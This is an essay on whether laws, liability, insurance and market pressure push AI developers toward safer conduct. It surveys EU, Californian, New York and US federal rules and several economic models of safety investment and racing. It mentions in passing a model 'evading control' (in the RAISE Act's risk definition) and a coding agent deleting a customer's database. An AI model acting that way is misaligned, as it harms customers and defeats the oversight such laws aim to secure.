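# Regulation and market pressure as drivers of safer AI development

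## The question, the rules in force and the market pressures

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how much effort to put into making it safe, including how long to test a model before release, which requests it should refuse, and when to hold a product back. These decisions depend partly on what the company's leaders and staff care about and partly on outside pressure. A law can impose fines for carelessness, a court can order a company to pay for an injury, a large customer can leave, and an insurer can refuse cover. Whether such pressure makes AI systems less harmful is an empirical question. Another question is whether it could secure safety even if developers' own priorities did not change. If it could, it would matter much less who runs the leading companies.

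An external mechanism here means anything outside a company that changes which actions are in the company's interest. Internal values are what its leaders and staff would prioritise if no outside reward or penalty depended on it. External mechanisms include binding rules, which are legal requirements backed by a penalty or a power to stop a product, and market pressure, which consists of gains or losses from customers, competitors, investors or insurers. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, is enforced through the courts but affects a company mostly as a cost.

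### From pressure to less harm

For outside pressure to make AI safer, a rule or a market must put pressure on a developer, the developer must change what it does, that change must alter the system it releases, and the altered system must hurt fewer people. Any of these steps can happen without the next.

Suppose a law requires developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A company may comply by publishing one and changing nothing else. Or it may change its conduct by hiring a testing team, but then overrule the team at launch, so that customers get the same model they would have got anyway. Or the model may change and start refusing requests for fake nude pictures, but the people who want those pictures switch to a rival model that still makes them. In that case the law has changed the company's conduct and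 its model without reducing the harm to victims.

Compliance on paper, a change in what developers do and a fall in harm are separate outcomes. Compliance on paper is by far the easiest to study, because anyone can read a published document, while testing and launch decisions happen inside companies. An audit that finds high compliance is evidence about documents, but it is weak evidence about conduct and even weaker evidence about harm. A fall in harm also doesn't show that a rule caused it.

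Measuring the effect of a rule or market pressure also requires estimating what would have happened without it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* illustrates the difficulty. In its opening findings, legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks as an industry practice. The law will require the largest developers to publish one. If they do, a count of compliant companies will make the law look very successful, while a before-and-after comparison will make it look ineffective. Neither measures the law's effect, which is the difference between what the companies publish under the law and what they would have published without it. Nobody can observe the latter. The companies might have carried on as before, or they might have dropped their frameworks once competition tightened, in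 which case the law would have prevented a retreat without producing any visible change. Some may also have published early because they expected legislation, so the effect may have begun before the law did.

In other fields, researchers estimate what would have happened without a rule by comparing the firms or places it covers with similar ones it doesn't. This is difficult for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because there are only a handful of them and they tend to release the same model everywhere. A Californian rule may well change what a user in Ohio gets, which would make Ohio a poor comparison.

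### Why a market might supply too little safety

In an invented example, an extra round of testing costs a developer $2 million and lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by ten percentage points. The testing prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if nine-tenths of the loss would fall on strangers, the developer's own expected saving is only $1 million, and testing leaves it $1 million worse off. Economists call a cost that falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller an externality. If courts would make the developer bear half of the total loss, its expected saving rises to $5 million and the testing pays for itself, even though nobody at the company cares more about strangers than before. This is the argument that outside pressure can make developers act more safely without changing their values. Formal models of safety investment start from this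 kind of calculation and add rivals and regulators.

Apps that undress people in photographs create an almost pure externality. The buyer gets the picture and the seller gets the money, but the harm falls on the person depicted, who had no part in the sale. The problem gets worse as the apps get better at satisfying their customers.

A market can also fail because buyers can't judge what they are buying. George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, is the classic account. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will offer only the price of an average car, so owners of good cars decline to sell, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether an AI model writes decent code, but has almost no way to find out whether it would help a stranger make a weapon or unfairly mark down certain job applicants. If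 buyers can't see a difference in safety, they won't pay for it, and a developer can't earn back what it spent on safety.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page, which explains the EU's law to the public, argues that rules are needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in, say, hiring. The New York legislators wrote that not all developers were providing information that was "consistent and sufficient", and concluded that disclosure had to be mandatory and standardised. Disclosure is a sensible remedy when buyers and the public lack information. It does much less about an externality, such as the harm an undressing app does to the people pictured, because the app's buyer already knows what it does.

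Some harms are too thinly spread or too slow to appear for market pressure to address. If a million people lose five dollars each, the total loss is five million dollars, but hardly any of them has a reason to call a lawyer. Damage that takes several years to surface may appear after the model has been retired and the people who approved it have left. Liability also has a limited effect on the very worst accidents, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so once damages exceed its assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra.

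### Why it might supply some

Many of the biggest buyers of AI are businesses that suffer the consequences when it fails. A bank whose lending tool makes bad decisions loses money on the loans and may have to answer to its regulator. A company whose coding agent deletes a customer's database has to explain the loss to that customer. These buyers have a reason, and often the staff, to ask for test results and write penalties into the contract.

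Reputation is a looser form of pressure. A developer that hopes to sell many products over many years has a lot to lose from a scandal, but only if the public hears about the failure and can tell whose model was responsible. Insurers have a more direct interest, since they pay for the losses they cover. They can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them, which puts a price on risks those customers might prefer to ignore. But they need enough past claims to tell careful customers from careless ones. An insurer that charges everyone the same premium may even weaken customers' reason to take care.

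This suggests that market pressure should be strongest for failures that the customer notices and suffers from, such as unreliable output or leaked company data, and weakest for harms that customers do to other people. Sometimes it will work against safety, because many customers would like a model that refuses less. Evidence that the market rewards reliability therefore doesn't show, without further argument, that it also rewards preventing misuse or reducing catastrophic risk.

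### The EU AI Act

The most extensive binding rule written specifically for AI is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a model or system, from deployers, which use it. Most of the demanding duties fall on providers, and their strictness depends on the system's purpose.

The Commission counts nine banned practices, among them social scoring, harmful manipulation, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next tier, high-risk systems, includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk-management process, check the quality of their training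 data, keep records, build in human oversight and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. A lighter tier of transparency duties requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect them. It also requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. Most AI systems fall outside these groups and face few or no duties.

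The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Article 53 requires their providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

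These duties are broad. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced that month that it would not sign. A provider may rely on the code to demonstrate that it meets its obligations, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, describes the legal effect of such codes as limited. They do not create a "presumption of conformity", so a regulator need not assume that a company following the code has obeyed the law.

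The dates and the maximum fines, after the amendment, are these:

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| General-purpose model duties | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
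| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; marking of synthetic content by 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

If a small or medium-sized company breaks the bans, the transparency duties or the high-risk duties, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The amendment extended this relief to somewhat larger firms, which the EU calls small mid-caps, for the transparency and high-risk duties but not for the bans. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is the higher figure, whatever their size. For a very large company, the percentage sets the maximum, so at 3%, a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

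The enforcement date for general-purpose models matters when interpreting the evidence, because between August 2025 and August 2026 providers had duties but the Commission could not yet fine them. The Commission can now fine providers, demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

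Accounts of the amendment disagree about when the EU adopted it, mostly because they pick different steps in the procedure. Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026, the Council decided on 29 June, and the signing followed on 8 July. The Official Journal of the European Union published *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July, and the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) noted that it entered into force three days later. That was 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun to apply.

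The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise providers. A study of hiring or credit software sold in 2026 therefore cannot measure the effects of those duties. At best, it can detect companies' preparations for them.

The amendment also clarified an exemption that could matter more than the delay. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, and one unit lawfully sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption appears to reward providers for launching before the deadline and then leaving the design alone, even though the law is meant to promote safety.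 Nobody can yet know how many providers will do this.

The lawmakers tightened the Act in one place, to address the externality described above. Since 2 December 2026 a provider may not sell a system intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Nor may it sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The lawmakers' examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely. Unlike most of the rules that follow, this one applies to the system itself, and a provider cannot satisfy it with a document.

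### California and New York

Two American states have passed closely similar laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment to it on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

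Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. In New York, a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model providing expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must explain how the developer sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from models used only internally. The developer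 must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or within 24 hours in either state if lives are in imminent danger. The penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from the original $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that counts as large, a first fine in New York would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it would be negligible.

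Both laws have the developer write the standard and the state punish departures from it. Neither lets officials block a model because its risks are too high. In New York, a developer may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days. A company can comply fully by keeping modest promises, and promising more gives the attorney general more to sue over. This would probably favour cautious wording, unless customers or the press punish a weak framework. The legislators seem to have counted on such scrutiny, since their stated aim was "to create more transparency" and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

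However, the New York State Senate text limits the information available for scrutiny. Developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The supervising office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028. The definition of an incident is also narrow, and includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if it results in death or bodily injury. Even after 2028, it may be hard to tell from New York's reports whether harm has fallen.

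### Where US federal law stands

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute that regulates frontier AI developers or overrides the state laws. There has been a year-long fight over pre-emption, the principle that a valid federal law displaces conflicting state law.

President Trump began the federal effort to override state AI laws with Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order and what followed. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection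 agency, sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly displace a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state laws in this way, and no court has settled the matter.

The pressure may still have had an effect. Colorado had passed a broad AI Act in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement built mainly around giving people notice. The privacy group said that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The order of events suggests that the lawsuits contributed, but Colorado might have rewritten the law anyway. The episode does show that a binding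 rule can be weakened before it applies to anyone, and a developer deciding how much to spend on compliance will take that into account.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft came soon after Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill and would have set federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

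The same two representatives also proposed the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would not affect general law, rules for deployers or protections for children. It would also go further than either state law by allowing the federal government to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

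How much of the state laws would survive depends on wording that is still changing. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. Democrats take over the House in January, which probably improves that version's chances, but someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective. Unless Congress passes a statute or a court intervenes, California's law stays in force and New York's begins to apply on 1 January.

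## What economic models predict

How much a developer spends on safety usually depends partly on the companies that build products on its model, the rivals trying to launch first, and a regulator that may or may not notice a breach. Economists and computer scientists have built economic models that add these parties to the cost calculation above. These models can't show that a rule has worked, but they can show whether the argument for it is consistent and which assumptions it depends on. Sometimes a modest change in those assumptions reverses the conclusion. Most of the models assume that companies pursue only their own gain, so they are a fair test of the idea that outside pressure could make AI safer without companies having better values.

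### Which company a rule should bind

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a provider that builds a general-purpose model and a deployer that adapts it to one use, such as medical screening. This deployer does more than use a finished product. Under the EU AI Act, a company that built a hiring tool on somebody else's model would normally count as the tool's provider rather than its deployer.

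The provider moves first and brings the model to a safety level β0. The deployer then raises it to β1, and customers pay an amount proportional to that final level. The two companies have already agreed how to split the revenue. Each pays a cost that grows with the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. If r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ the provider's share, and c0 and c1 the two companies' cost rates, their payoffs are:

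Provider: δ × r × β1 − c0 × β0²

Deployer: (1 − δ) × r × β1 − c1 × (β1 − β0)²

Suppose r is 2, the companies split the revenue equally, and both cost rates are 1. Each company then earns the final safety level minus the square of its own contribution. Each extra unit of safety earns the deployer 1 and costs it twice the amount it has already added, so it stops at 0.5. The provider faces the same tradeoff and also adds 0.5. The product reaches a safety level of 1.0, and each company earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

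Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer's finished product to reach a safety level of at least 0.8, which is below the 1.0 the market already delivers. If the provider stops contributing, the deployer must supply all 0.8 itself. The deployer would then earn 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, which is still better than leaving the market. The provider would earn 0.8 without spending anything, more than the 0.75 it earned before, so it stops contributing and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Without the rule, the provider would have earned only 0.5 by stopping, because the deployer would have added only its usual 0.5.

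The same formulas give the outcome of other rules:

| Minimum safety required | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deployer 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Deployer 0.8, provider 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deployer 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Deployer 2.0, provider 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

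Adding a minimum of 0.5 for the provider restores the original outcome. A minimum of 0.25 would be enough, because a provider that must contribute that much no longer gains by leaving the rest to the deployer. A stricter minimum of 1.2 for the deployer alone raises safety, but the provider contributes only enough to keep the deployer from giving up, and the deployer makes no profit.

In this example, a safety minimum for the deployer alone is harmful only if it is between 0.75 and 1.0. Laufer and colleagues proved that a harmful range exists just below the unregulated safety level whenever costs take this form and both companies get part of the revenue. Their simulations suggest that the range widens as the provider's share of revenue grows. They also simulated one provider and three deployers, all choosing performance as well as safety. A safety minimum for the deployers alone made the product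 less safe in two of the three markets.

In the last row of the table, minimums for both companies double the level of safety and also raise both companies' profits. Each would benefit if both did more, but the deployer moves last and would do better by breaking any promise to do so. A law makes the promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

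The EU's rules partly follow the deployer-only pattern. The high-risk duties will bind whoever sells the finished hiring or credit tool, while the provider of the underlying AI model mostly has to document it, unless it is classed as a systemic risk. Whether this encourages the provider to do less about safety depends on the economic model's assumption that the provider receives the same share of revenue however little it contributes. The economic model also assumes that customers pay for every unit of safety, so it applies to reliability but is of little use for analysing harms to third parties.

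### When deployers compete

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more reassuring result. In its model, one provider sells several competing deployers access to its AI, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agency money, through lost reputation or fines, but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider and the deployers can both make accidents rarer by paying for more safety training data. The provider invests first, then bargains with each deployer over its fee. The deployers then add their own data and compete for customers.

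Each deployer chooses its own amount of data, k, to keep the sum of its accident losses and its data costs as low as possible:

A × b / (k + n^ρ)^β + λ × k

Here n is the amount of data the provider has used, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts it because general data suits the deployer's task less well. The size of accident costs is b, the price of data is λ, and the learning exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates. A measures how much profit the deployer loses when its costs rise. The solution is:

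k = k_m − n^ρ (or zero, if the provider has already done enough), where k_m = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

The deployer adds enough to the provider's investment to reach a target total, k_m. If the learning exponent is 1, the target grows with the square root of the cost of an accident, so doubling that cost raises the target by about 41%. A deployer that gets almost nothing from its provider would raise its own investment by the same percentage. One that relies on its provider for part of the target would raise its own investment by a larger percentage, because the provider's part stays the same. Doubling the cost of an accident lowers the accident rate by only about 29%, and a regulator who wanted to halve the rate through fines would have to make accidents four times as expensive.

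In the model, a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Part of its gain is their loss, so deployers as a group would make more money if they all spent less on safety. With five deployers whose products are halfway to being interchangeable, each one's safety target is about 50% above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. But targets fall as the number of deployers grows, because each new rival shrinks the others' sales and leaves them less to protect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds a similarly mixed picture in older economic work on product safety. Firms selling close substitutes may do too much on safety as they compete, while firms with captive customers do too little.

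The provider underinvests in safety more than the deployers do, because its safety data helps every deployer at once but it recovers only what it can win back in each negotiation over fees. Suppose it has half of the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription, and produces data with a ρ of 0.5. While the deployers are still adding data of their own, the provider will gather only about a quarter of the amount that would maximise everyone's combined profit. The deployers would pay for more if they could act together, but each negotiates alone. A moderate legal minimum for the provider can therefore raise the industry's profit as well as its safety.

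Tsoy finds that a legal minimum does not backfire. A minimum below the deployers' target changes nothing, and a higher one increases total investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to the stylised costs in their model and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Two features of Tsoy's model probably explain most of the difference. First, deployers already make up for anything the provider leaves out, so a legal minimum gives the provider no new guarantee. Second, the companies settle the fee after the provider has invested, so a provider that saves its customers money can charge them more. In practice, the risk of backfiring depends on whether providers can charge more for models that make their customers' compliance cheaper.

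Tsoy's reassuring result covers only smaller errors that fall steadily as training data grows, and excludes catastrophic risks. The analysis of regulation assumes perfect enforcement, with effective audits and fines large enough to ensure compliance. Harm to the public affects decisions only to the extent that the deployer bears its cost, and the main measure of welfare omits accident harm to consumers. Very strict rules may also lead deployers to stop using the AI model, or the provider to leave the market.

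### Races between developers

The supply-chain models leave out the race between developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early account of why that race might reduce safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

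In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team trims its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each win that it takes from a rival is worth s × e. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which with n equal teams is one race in n. It stops trimming when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives:

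s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity and a μ (how much skill matters) of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, they would choose full safety. Teams also cut safety less when μ is higher, because a given cut then gives them a smaller advantage.

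A team's safety level affects its chance of winning only in comparison with its rival's, so if a regulator could hold both teams to a level of 0.9, neither would become less likely to win. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. Both teams would want this rule, but if they only promised each other to follow it, each would gain by breaking the promise.

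It is less clear what rules should require, especially on disclosure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information makes the race more dangerous. If both teams in the example learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. That result would count against transparency laws. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms decide over time how fast to advance while a safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. If either firm exceeds that level, both risk a common disaster. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities until they deploy them.

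The difference seems to come from timing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes the Armstrong model as a static race, which doesn't address whether firms can observe and respond to one another. In a race that unfolds over months, a firm that sees a rival slow down may have a reason to slow down too. When the danger is high relative to profits, the firms in *Racing to Ruin* want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition. Real developers watch each other and adjust, so the newer models seem more realistic. But those models support disclosure of what developers have built internally, which goes further than publishing a safety framework.

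Economic models also disagree about whether fear of a disaster would be enough to restrain developers without any rules. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At levels in between, either can be stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, rivals race ahead no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Relying on self-preservation would therefore be rash.

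Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe would wipe out all three, while a commercial prize tends to go to whoever arrives early. Under a common rule that maximised the developers' joint payoff, a month's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the cumulative risk of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points, which roughly offsets the loss from receiving the money a month later. A developer acting in its own interest requires a reduction of about 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the risk its speed adds and because every month of delay improves its rivals' odds of winning the prize.

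In the main scenario, the racing developers get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. These are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that developers would race at the assumed speed. The comparisons between policies are more useful than the levels:

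| Change to the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None: three developers race | 75% |
| Two developers instead of three | 53% |
| Four developers instead of three | 81% |
| Every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5% | 54% |
| Each developer counts all the danger its own research adds | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 12% |
| A common limit on research | 6% |

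Forcing developers to spend five times as much on safety helps less than one might expect, because they respond by racing faster. Making each developer account for all the danger its own research adds, as an ideal liability rule might, helps considerably more, but the prize for speed still keeps them well above the coordinated outcome. Audits that don't limit speed don't slow the race. Gan applies this finding to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limits on speed. One developer's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly, if at all.

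If every developer publishes its capability research immediately, the model predicts the same slow pace as under the common rule, because nobody can get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real releases come with a delay and also reach foreign rivals. The model also leaves out losses to anyone other than the developers, so even its common rule serves only the companies' joint interest. A rule that counted the public's losses would presumably be stricter.

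### Paying private inspectors

Enforcing a rule on every AI developer requires someone who can tell whether they are obeying it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, while leaving the standards to industry lets private companies make choices that belong to the public. They propose that governments set the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to develop better and cheaper inspection methods. Clark works at Anthropic, a developer that such a system would cover.

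*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) tests this idea with an evolutionary model in which companies and regulators tend to copy whoever is doing best and occasionally try something new. It bases the race between companies on *To regulate or not* (2019). Careful companies pay for safety, while careless ones move faster but risk a disaster that costs them their gains. In one scenario, carelessness makes a company 50% faster and carries a 60% risk of disaster. Two careful companies have an average payoff of 49 each, and two careless ones 30. But a careful company facing a careless one loses the prize and ends up with −1. Once carelessness is the norm, no company gains by being the first to become careful, although all would be better off if everyone did.

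A private regulator can break this pattern if it invests in good inspection, which costs it 1 unit and catches careless companies 60% of the time. Without that investment it catches nobody. Companies see how much effort the regulator is making before they decide how to behave. If the government pays the regulator a bounty for each careless company it catches, good inspection loses money, because companies behave well when they see it and the regulator earns no bounties to cover its investment. Regulators learn to stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners.

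Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator unless it misses a careless company. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator that inspects well earns 0.2 when all its companies behave well, while one that inspects poorly and misses careless companies loses the payment and earns nothing. Good inspection is therefore profitable even when it finds nothing wrong, though some regulators still become complacent after a quiet period. In the model, companies' behaviour came closest to what society would want at a detection rate of about 0.6. Much higher rates made companies slow down even when the risks were low.

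The scheme requires a government that can detect what a private regulator has missed, and doing so takes much of the expertise the government hoped to buy. The model also assigns companies to regulators, so it can't predict whether companies would shop around for a lenient one.

### Fines and the chance of getting caught

In the standard economic account of deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment, the expected cost of a breach is the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty. A company that cares only about money will commit any breach that earns more than that.

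The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual revenue, which is $1.5 billion for a developer with revenue of $50 billion. If that developer puts its chance of detection at 20%, the expected fine is at most $300 million, or about two days' revenue. Even if detection is certain, the maximum fine of $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53 is about 10 minutes of the developer's revenue.

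Whether $300 million is enough to deter a breach depends on how much the developer gains from it. Suppose skipping a round of required tests lets the developer launch a product a month early, and the product makes $5 billion a year in profit. The extra month is worth about $417 million, so the breach is profitable unless the chance of detection is above 28%. Under SB 53, it would be profitable even if detection were certain, unless the state could count several hundred separate violations. Where the law caps the fine, hiring more inspectors may be the only way to strengthen deterrence, and it stops helping once detection is certain.

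The power to take a product off the market can be a stronger deterrent. If a regulator withdrew the same product for six months, the developer would lose $2.5 billion. A 20% chance of that is an expected loss of $500 million, which is more than the gain from launching early. The European Commission has this power, but officials in California and New York don't. These figures probably understate deterrence somewhat, because they leave out bad publicity, legal costs and many managers' reluctance to break the law at all. But that reluctance comes partly from internal values, so an argument about outside pressure alone can't rely on it.

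### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability lets regulators avoid writing detailed rules in advance. If a company must pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to find the cheapest precautions itself. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that charging a developer for the actual damage leads it to test and release its product exactly as society would wish, provided the developer and society agree about the risks.

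It seems more natural to assume that developers are more optimistic than society about the risk of harm. Suppose a product would earn $5 million but might cause $100 million of harm. Society puts the chance of harm at 10%, so the expected harm is $10 million, which exceeds the earnings, and the product should stay off the market. The developer puts the chance at 1%, expects to pay $1 million in compensation, and launches. Liability for the full harm doesn't deter the developer because it thinks it probably won't have to pay.

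A tax charged in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, could correct for this in principle. But the right amount depends on how optimistic the developer is, and in the model more pessimistic developers pay less, so every developer has a reason to feign pessimism. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a regulator does better by controlling the release directly. When the risks are uncertain enough, the regulator requires a trial with a limited number of users, then approves the product or withdraws it. This result assumes that society's estimate of the risk is right and that withdrawing a product ends the harm. Neither assumption is certain to hold for AI, and a stolen or openly published model can't be recalled.

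The case for relying on outside pressure has a gap, because charging developers for harm influences them only to the extent that they believe harm is likely. A developer who cares about strangers but is sure that nothing will go wrong may take more risks than one who is indifferent to strangers but realistic about the odds.

A company's assets limit how much it can pay in damages, which also weakens its reason to take precautions. Suppose a company has $2 billion in assets and its model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year. A precaution that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year but save the company only $1 million, so the company won't take it. Lawyers call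 such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay a court's judgment in full. Trout points out that large firms can be judgment-proof too, though for a firm with considerable assets this matters only in very large catastrophes.

### When compulsory insurance helps

Insurance can restore the missing incentive by replacing a small chance of bankruptcy with a yearly premium. An insurer that covered the whole $100 billion would have to charge at least $100 million a year. If it halved the premium for a company that halved its risk, the $10 million precaution would save the company $50 million. The law would have to make the insurance compulsory, because no company would choose to pay $100 million a year to cover losses of which it would bear only $2 million.

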